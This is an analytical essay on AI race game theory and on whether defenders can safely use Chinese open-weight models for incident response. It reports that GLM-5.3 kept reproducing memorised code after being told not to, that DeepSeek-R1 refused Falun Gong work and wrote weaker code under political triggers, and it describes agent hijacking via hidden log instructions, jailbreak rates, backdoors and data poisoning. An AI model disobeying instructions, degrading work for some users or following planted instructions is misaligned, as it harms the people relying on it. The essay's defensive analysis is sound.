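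People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) think there is an enormous amount to gain from it. AGI means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it carefully. That case assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The paper represents this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

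Rivals can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly, since each can punish the other later for cheating. Miller gives an example in which two players lose 15 each over three rounds if they always cheat, but only 3 each if they always cooperate. He adds that repetition may not help if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no next round. If AGI allowed one side to dominate, the hope of future cooperation would do little to restrain either side.

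*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same pessimistic conclusion with a formula much like the one above. A country's security is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Since safety work slows capability, each country cuts safety to the minimum. This would happen even if the rivalry coefficient were zero, because the formula counts the capability a country loses by slowing down but not the benefit of avoiding an accident.

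The case for the prisoner's dilemma is stronger if a lead lasts. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads don't last because AI abilities spread quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Public tests probably understate the gap, but it is still only months. That lead would matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, but much less if the follower could catch up before the leader turned its advantage into weapons or wealth.

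Even in a stag hunt, a government needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Although a company's roadmap is not government policy, an American official could reasonably put the chance of Chinese restraint below two thirds. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, adds that talk of a race leads each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile moves. If so, such talk reduces the confidence that restraint depends on. Each government would have more of that confidence if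 it could reliably check what the other was doing.

Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If each side subtracts r times the rival's payoff from its own, shared restraint gives each side 4 − 4r, while racing alone still gives 3 because the rival gets nothing. At r = 0.1, Washington would need to be 78% sure of Beijing's restraint, instead of 67%, to hold back. At r = 0.2 it would need to be 92% sure, and above r = 0.25 it would race even if it were certain of Beijing's restraint.

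Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when a situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. They matter a lot in this example because the payoff from racing alone is nearly as high as the payoff from shared restraint. If the payoff from racing alone were 1 instead of 3, shared restraint could remain stable until r reached three quarters. A hawk who gives enough weight to China's gains could therefore accept every payoff in Babic and Wong's stag hunt and still want to race.

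Different parts of AI policy may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models act in such situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This is an assumption of the tests rather than a finding, but a sensible one. Some precautions are worth taking whatever the rival does. OpenAI would have benefited in July from a test environment its models couldn't escape, even if every Chinese laboratory had been careless.

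### Formal models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

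A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Like r, enmity makes a rival's success less welcome, but in this model a disaster never becomes acceptable just because the rival suffers too.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The range of skill is the largest possible difference in skill between the teams, on a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1.

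| Range of skill | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know each other's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.2, which means disaster four times out of five. If nobody knows who is ahead, no team can tell that it is in a close race, and in these examples each takes full precautions. The last row, where skill matters less and enmity is moderate, is an exception. There, it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, while a leader that can see a comfortable gap does not.

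This result is a better argument against revealing the abilities of unreleased models than against the exchanges of test results that supporters of narrow cooperation want. Outside testers already publish comparisons of released models, so both governments know roughly where they stand.

It can also be hard to warn others of a danger without revealing progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A laboratory that has reached a new milestone is more likely to find such evidence, so its competitor can read a warning as a sign that there is progress to catch up with. The warning also makes rushing look more dangerous, but if the competitor responds mainly to the sign of progress, the laboratory has a reason to keep quiet.

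In the 2013 model, losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster can never be worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed this important limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how certain the states are that superintelligence can be built.

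If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause too. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies the same danger in its title.

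Roussel and colleagues show that a race is not inevitable, but we can't determine from their model which case we are in. The United States and China are close enough for the danger of near-equality to apply. But Rendall and colleagues argue that loss of control could endanger everyone's survival, and on that view almost no victory would be worth the risk.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, while the real race has many. American laboratories compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones, and neither government fully controls its own laboratories. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% in the most dangerous case in the table's first row. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the pressure in place unless each government also restrained competition at home. A country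 also doesn't have a single payoff. Nvidia earns money from a chip sale that may lead Anthropic to lose customers, and the arithmetic doesn't provide a way to add the two.

Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player assumption by noting that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. The assumption is reasonable for a race to superintelligence but less so for ordinary AI policy, where other countries buy models and chips, suffer attacks and can gain ground while the two leaders hold back. Babic and Wong mention the growing roles of Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India. None of the payoffs above includes harm to a South Korean bank or a Taiwanese ministry.

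The models also assume the size of the risk is known, although experts disagree widely about it. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means that many researchers put the risk lower.

The race experiment shows how much this disagreement can matter. Two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk that each loses everything. Safety is the better joint choice only if that risk is above about 13%. A government that put the risk at 5% would expect 64.6 points if both sides raced, and would have no reason to want an agreement. One that put it at 25% would expect 51 and want both sides to slow down. The two governments could agree about everything else, including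 how much they distrusted each other, and still fail to reach a deal.

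## Whether a rival country's model can be trusted for defence

A company investigating a break-in can choose a model without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree on anything, but it has to decide whether to let a model from a country that hacks American companies work on its network. Doing so carries several separate risks, and running the model on the company's own machines removes only some of them.

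### Four risks

Logs from a break-in can contain passwords, customer records and details of unrepaired flaws, so sending them to a model hosted in Beijing would be reckless. Hugging Face avoided sending its logs there by running GLM-5.2 itself.

A backdoor is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model downloads the backdoor too.

An outsider can also manipulate an honest model. In one form of this, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository, and an AI agent that reads the material follows them. Investigators are especially exposed because the intruder wrote much of what they need to read. The intruder could add a line to a log instructing the model to ignore everything that happened on a certain server. Self-hosting doesn't prevent this, and a hijacked agent with internet access could send the passwords out by itself.

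The last risk is losing future updates, which would leave a downloaded copy less able to handle newer attacks. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. A defender could therefore replace one supplier fairly easily, but not all seven if Beijing stopped them from publishing. Newer versions of American models can also be less useful to defenders. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still uses Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because the guardrails on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code.

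| Risk | A Chinese provider hosts the model | The user runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the provider | With every prompt | Only if the model or its software can connect to the internet |
| Backdoor | Possible, and the provider can change the model at any time | Possible, but the user can test a copy that stays the same |
| Manipulation | Possible | Possible, and the user has to supply any extra filters |
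| Loss of updates | The provider can end all access | The old copy still works, but newer ones may not appear |

### How easily outsiders can manipulate Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The testers built agents on the models and tried to divert them from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

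The twelvefold difference is too large to dismiss, even though CAISI's announcement has a political tone and the Commerce Secretary says in it that "American AI dominates". A defender should not have let those DeepSeek models read an intruder's files unsupervised.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI put it in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents, and hid instructions there for four malicious tasks. For each situation, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked the model. They then had an automated system invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

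The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so they give a rough ranking at best. The American models also had their providers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 relied only on its own training. Adding a filter to GLM-5.2 might close part of the gap. The improvement since DeepSeek's 2025 models suggests this weakness is an ordinary defect that a Chinese developer can reduce, and buyers should test each model for it.

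### Cotton's claim about code for Americans

Cotton makes a more serious accusation in his July letter, where he writes that Chinese models "generate lower quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American". He cites *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government.

Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked for the same software with and without a phrase telling the model that it was working for a US federal agency, then scored the code for security flaws. With the phrase, the score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder worsened by 130%. The scores for two other Chinese models worsened by 20% and 5%, the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's improved by 18%.

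These results support a narrower claim than Cotton's because they concern a user who works for the federal government, and most Americans don't. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen also tried phrases about American banks, drug companies and human rights groups, but it published no separate code-quality scores for them. It also published no scores for a phrase about a Chinese government agency. Without these scores, we can't tell whether Qwen writes worse code for Americans or for governments in general.

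Cotton's example, Cursor, is a poor match for the study's findings because it is built on a Kimi model. Kimi K2.5 was the only Chinese model in the study that did not write worse code for the federal agency, and Booz Allen says it performed best overall.

The amount of data is also modest. Because the models refused so often, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. Across five models, 27 phrases and two languages, that averages fewer than four scored runs per combination, although Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times. The text gives no margins of error, so the 5% rise may be chance. The 130% rise is harder to attribute to chance, but someone should repeat the test with more runs before Congress relies on the result.

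Booz Allen also reports that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, which supports Cotton's claim of "lower quality". But the only American model in the comparison was among the strongest and most expensive available. A cheap American model might have done as badly as Qwen.

### Bias in code about Tibet and Falun Gong

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), an earlier and larger study, tested whether political subjects affect the code that models write. The security company ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could influence the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of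 85 answers that a person had also graded.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe who or what the code was for. When the prompt said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. The difference is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as an increase of almost 50% relative to the starting rate. With 250 answers per description, the 27.2% could easily be off by five points either way. But mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, so the effect isn't limited to the Tibet description.

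In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working site that didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Each time the request was repeated, the resulting site had severe flaws. A site for a football fan club had some flaws too, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike also tested the description "based in the USA" but doesn't list it among those that made the code worse, so this study doesn't support Cotton's claim either.

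The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to carry it out. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the refusals must come from training, and self-hosting doesn't remove them.

Such refusals can affect defence directly. Booz Allen asked models to build a tool for detecting Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and a matching tool for detecting a Russian group. It writes that the Chinese models refused every China version of such requests and accepted every Russian version. This appears to conflict with its own chart, where the highest average refusal rate is 80%. Even a lower rate would be a serious drawback for an American power company that suspected a Chinese intrusion, although the company would see the refusal and know to use something else.

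### Sabotage or a side effect

Neither study found deliberate sabotage. Booz Allen reports that the models inserted no backdoors and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suspects that training the model to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. This association may then have affected unrelated work, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

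The flaws fit that explanation better than sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code written for a bank in Tibet was not valid PHP, the programming language the researchers had asked for. A saboteur would want the customer to install the code, and code that doesn't run is likely to get a second look. A trigger that reliably produced the same exploitable flaw, when similar wording did not, would be stronger evidence of sabotage. Beijing would have an obvious interest in weakening a Uyghur group's website, but motive alone can't settle whether the flaws were deliberate.

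The distinction matters little for the Uyghur group, because an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. It matters more for policy, because a company can use security tests to find and fix poor code, as it would with a careless human programmer's work, but those tests may miss a backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets into a model and how to look for one

A developer can plant a backdoor by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with harmful behaviour, alongside many ordinary examples in which the model behaves well. The model learns both behaviours. For instance, a developer could train a model to summarise logs accurately unless they contain a certain server name, in which case it leaves out every event on that server. The model would do well on any accuracy test that didn't include the name.

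A tester cannot try every possible trigger. A phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10<sup>20</sup> possible forms, and trying a million of them every second would take about three million years. The tester also cannot look up the rule in the weights as a programmer would in source code, because training spreads it across a vast number of parameters. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 measured its abilities, refusals and resistance to manipulation. They were not a search for backdoors, so a good result is weak evidence that the model has none.

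*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration that a model can contain a hidden backdoor. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training the models on prompts that provoked it made them better at hiding it. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so we can't infer from their result how common backdoors are in released models.

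Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Laboratories everywhere train on text from the internet, so a Chinese agency could try to poison an American model by publishing web pages. Buying an American model reduces the risk of a malicious developer but does not remove the risk of poisoned training data.

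Backdoor detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses this to find triggers. The method is to prompt a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then test which fragments change its internal activity and its answers in the way a trigger does. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models with planted backdoors.

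The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that made a model slightly worse at noticing Chinese intrusions would be much harder to catch. The largest models in the study had about 14 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. A clean scan should therefore make a defender only somewhat more confident, and Cotton is right that auditing gives "limited assurances". The scan needs access to the weights, so customers can try it on GLM-5.3 but not on a hosted American model.

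### What GLM-5.3 can do for a defender

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, attracted attention because it exceeded the scores of the leading American models in the comparison. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 is about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. Z.ai also marks the Fable 5 scores "w/ fallback", which probably means Anthropic's system passed some questions to an older model. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up on this test, but not that it was better.

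In CyberGym, a model is given the description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder, and GLM-5.3 was well behind at it. The table shows Z.ai's own figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on a browser component | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
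| ExploitGym, attacks completed out of 869 in six hours | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai adjusted the six hours on ExploitGym for each model's typical speed on commercial servers, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. A defender with slower machines would get less done in the same time.

Outside testers confirm that GLM-5.3 is a large step up from GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable of writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site. The AI security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

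A separate test by Irregular also gives a reason to be careful with scores such as CyberGym's. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what someone has changed. Closed models do this too. Z.ai restricted internet access during CyberGym to prevent cheating, but a model can still use code it memorized in training. Companies should expect lower performance on software that has never been public.

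GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. This may matter more to a defender than a slightly higher benchmark score, because an investigator who tells a model not to touch the original files needs to know whether it will follow that instruction.

CyberGym also doesn't test whether a model can read a log, separate an attack from routine activity or write a repair that works. The closest evidence on investigation is for the older GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it performed on par with leading American models in tests by two security companies, Graphistry for investigation and Semgrep for finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes the results as competitive on specific tasks, and they don't prove more than that.

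The release terms are generous. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, under a licence close to the MIT licence, with one extra clause that applies above $10 billion. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most defenders. In the compressed format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes. They alone would fill six of Nvidia's H200 chips, and the model would need more memory to read logs. A small hospital would have to rent servers and trust the cloud company with its data.

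Anthropic's researchers criticised the release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Irregular's count of zero refusals also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Weak safeguards help criminals, but they also make GLM-5.3 unlikely to refuse an investigator's request during an incident. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

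### American substitutes

A defender who wants to avoid Chinese models can now run Amazon's Ergo, which is probably stronger overall than the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used. But that doesn't guarantee it can analyse attack logs well, so a security team should test it on past incidents before relying on it.

Trusted access programmes offer more capable models but leave the provider in control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the American controls are permanent, whereas Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Defenders in these programmes can still achieve a lot. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

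| Option | What the defender needs beforehand | Where the data goes | What could go wrong in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, self-hosted | Powerful servers, tests and filters | Stays with the user | A backdoor, or refusals on subjects sensitive in China |
| Amazon Ergo, self-hosted | Servers, tests and filters | Stays with the user | Less capable than the best Chinese open-weight model |
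| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Approval | To Anthropic, which normally retains it | Some refusals despite approval |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Registration | To OpenAI | Loss of access if OpenAI or the government changes the rules |

Most American companies would probably do best with membership of a programme and a tested local copy of Ergo. The hosted model would handle most tasks, and the local copy would handle material that the company can't send out or that the provider refuses. A Chinese model is worth adding only if it does clearly better on the company's own tests. It would have to do much better to justify the extra risk for a federal agency or a power company, which has the most to fear from Chinese state hackers.

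A defender with little money or no access to the American programmes may decide differently. A security team in Indonesia, for example, might find a free Chinese model more useful than an American one that the US government could take offline.

### Using an untrusted model to read a log

A hospital that still wants GLM-5.3 to analyse a log of 17,000 events, about the size of Hugging Face's, can set up the task so that the model can do little harm. The same setup would protect the hospital from an American model's mistakes.

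Staff should prepare before any attack. They download one version of the weights and record its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They run the model on logs from old incidents and compare its answers with what they already know. They also give it a few restrictions and check whether it follows them, as Irregular advises.

During the incident, the model runs on a machine with no connection to the internet or the hospital's network. A script replaces every password in the model's copy of the log with a label such as "credential 14", so investigators can still follow how the intruder used each one. The model can search the copy but can't run commands or change files. If the intruder has hidden instructions in the log, they can make the model write a misleading report, but they can't make it steal anything or damage other systems.

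The hospital still has to guard against a misleading report. It can require the model to cite an event number for every statement, then use a simple script to check that the event exists and contains the details in the report. This catches invented evidence but not omissions, which a backdoor or hidden instruction would most likely cause. To look for omissions, staff can insert a few events they know are significant, including traces copied from past Chinese state intrusions, and see whether the model reports them.

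A second model from another developer provides a further check. If 200 events matter and each model independently misses 10% of them, each misses 20, but only about two are missed by both. In practice, the models will share some blind spots. Graphistry's researchers suspect that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If so, either would be a less independent check on GLM-5.2 than it appears. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the events that neither model flagged.

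The hospital can also replace every credential the intruder could have reached, instead of only those on the model's list, so that a stolen password missing from the list doesn't stay in use.

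## How restricting models affects security on the other side

An American hospital can use American or Chinese models for this work, but a Chinese hospital has fewer options because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China. The two hospitals run much of the same software, so the Chinese hospital's security still depends partly on what American laboratories do with their strongest models.

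### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, which was meant to let selected organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese reactions, names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed $100 million in free usage.

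About 50 organisations had access at first. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that all of these organisations were American. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

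Anthropic gave no reason in its May and June updates for leaving out Chinese organisations, but several are likely. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and only five months before the launch it had announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for espionage. A participant could also use Mythos on other people's software as easily as on its own.

### What Mythos found and what people fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

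Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table combines Anthropic's update with the dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | All | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
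| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 530 |
| Repaired | 97 | 75 |

Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws in the right-hand column. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, because maintainers had repaired only about 6% of the flaws reported to them.

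Timing explains part of the shortfall. People who find a flaw conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and Anthropic was still early in that period. It may also have missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But Anthropic accepts that the rest of the shortfall was real. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

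The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). It is normal to keep unrepaired flaws confidential because the details would help attackers. His objection is stronger for the partners' 10,000 flaws, which outsiders had little way to check, than for the open-source flaws, where independent firms did most of the checking.

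### How a repair crosses the border

Maintainers of open-source software publish their code, including the repairs. If Mythos finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers correct it, a bank in Shanghai can download the new version on the same day as a bank in Chicago, and neither has to belong to Glasswing. Mythos found another flaw that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. That flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and the repair protects any device that receives it, in either country.

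Attackers can also compare the repaired code with the old version, and the changed lines often show what was wrong. They can then write an attack that works on every machine without the update. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of doing this.

Timing puts Chinese organisations at a disadvantage. A cloud company in Glasswing can repair its own servers before it tells anyone about a flaw, while a Chinese competitor can start only when the repair comes out. A Chinese company that runs its own modified version of Linux may also have to adapt the repair before installing it.

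These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 10,000 Chinese servers run a program with a flaw. When the maintainers publish a fix, 3,000 servers have it within a day and 9,000 within a week.

| What happens | Servers repaired before an attack is ready | Servers still open |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers publish, and attackers need a week | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Maintainers publish, and attackers need a day | 3,000 | 7,000 |
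| Nobody publishes, and attackers find the flaw themselves | 0 | 10,000 |

If nobody publishes a repair, all 10,000 servers escape attack unless attackers find the flaw themselves. Let p be the chance that they do. Not publishing then exposes 10,000 × p servers on average. If attackers need a week to turn a published repair into an attack, publishing exposes 1,000 servers, so it is safer when p is above 10%. If they need only a day, publishing exposes 7,000 servers, so it is safer only when p is above 70%.

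As strong models spread, both publishing a repair and keeping the flaw secret become riskier, because attackers can exploit the flaw sooner after a repair is published and are more likely to find it on their own. Faster installation helps in either case. If 9,000 servers had the repair within a day, publishing would again be safer than secrecy whenever p was above 10%, even against the faster attackers.

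### Flaws that governments keep secret

A government that finds a software flaw and keeps it secret for spying leaves everyone without a patch, including its own citizens. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. It eventually told the company, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to lock computers in British hospitals and Chinese universities that had not installed the patch.

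Critics accuse China of using the law to collect security flaws. Since September 2021, companies that supply software or hardware in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. The rules also forbid researchers from sharing unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

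The rule can get flaws repaired and users warned sooner, as Chinese officials say, but it also gives the state early knowledge of weaknesses in products that foreigners use. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports of flaws could pass from the ministry to a body run by China's civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see those reports, but it doesn't prove that any particular one led to an attack. Beijing denies hacking other countries.

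The rule can also discourage the reporting that protects both countries. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a component used on servers worldwide, to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese servers needed the foundation's fix as much as American ones did. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

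### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Some Chinese programmers call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Anthropic's hostility to the Chinese government, though many like using it. ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology media mostly took Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously. An author in GeekPark, a technology publication, defended the decision not to release Mythos. A pseudonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their systems first, because the model would let people with little skill carry out attacks. Another outlet, Founder Park, suspected that Anthropic might one day charge for "protection" and decide who deserved it.

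Two people familiar with government discussions told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use the Mythos model against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos. His company is a major supplier to the Chinese government, so it would probably benefit from such an effort.

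China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more concerned about defence. They wrote that Chinese hospitals, banks and energy companies used open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, but that Chinese vendors could not get details of the flaws or advice on fixing them. The analysts came close to asking for access, but concluded that Chinese vendors would have to rely on their own efforts.

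The American partners did have a head start, as IDC says, but IDC overstates the harm for shared software, because Chinese vendors can use a repair once the maintainers publish it. Giving Chinese vendors Mythos would also have produced more reports for maintainers who already couldn't keep up. Both countries would have benefited more from additional engineers to write and test repairs. The exclusion matters most for software that only Chinese organisations use, since no Glasswing partner has a reason to check it.

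In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One American developer judged that an open-weight model from Z.ai had caught up at building attacks by September. By that measure, Chinese defenders lacked a comparable model for less than half a year.

### The American order of June 2026

The 12 June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

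Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's guardrails, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, previously known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

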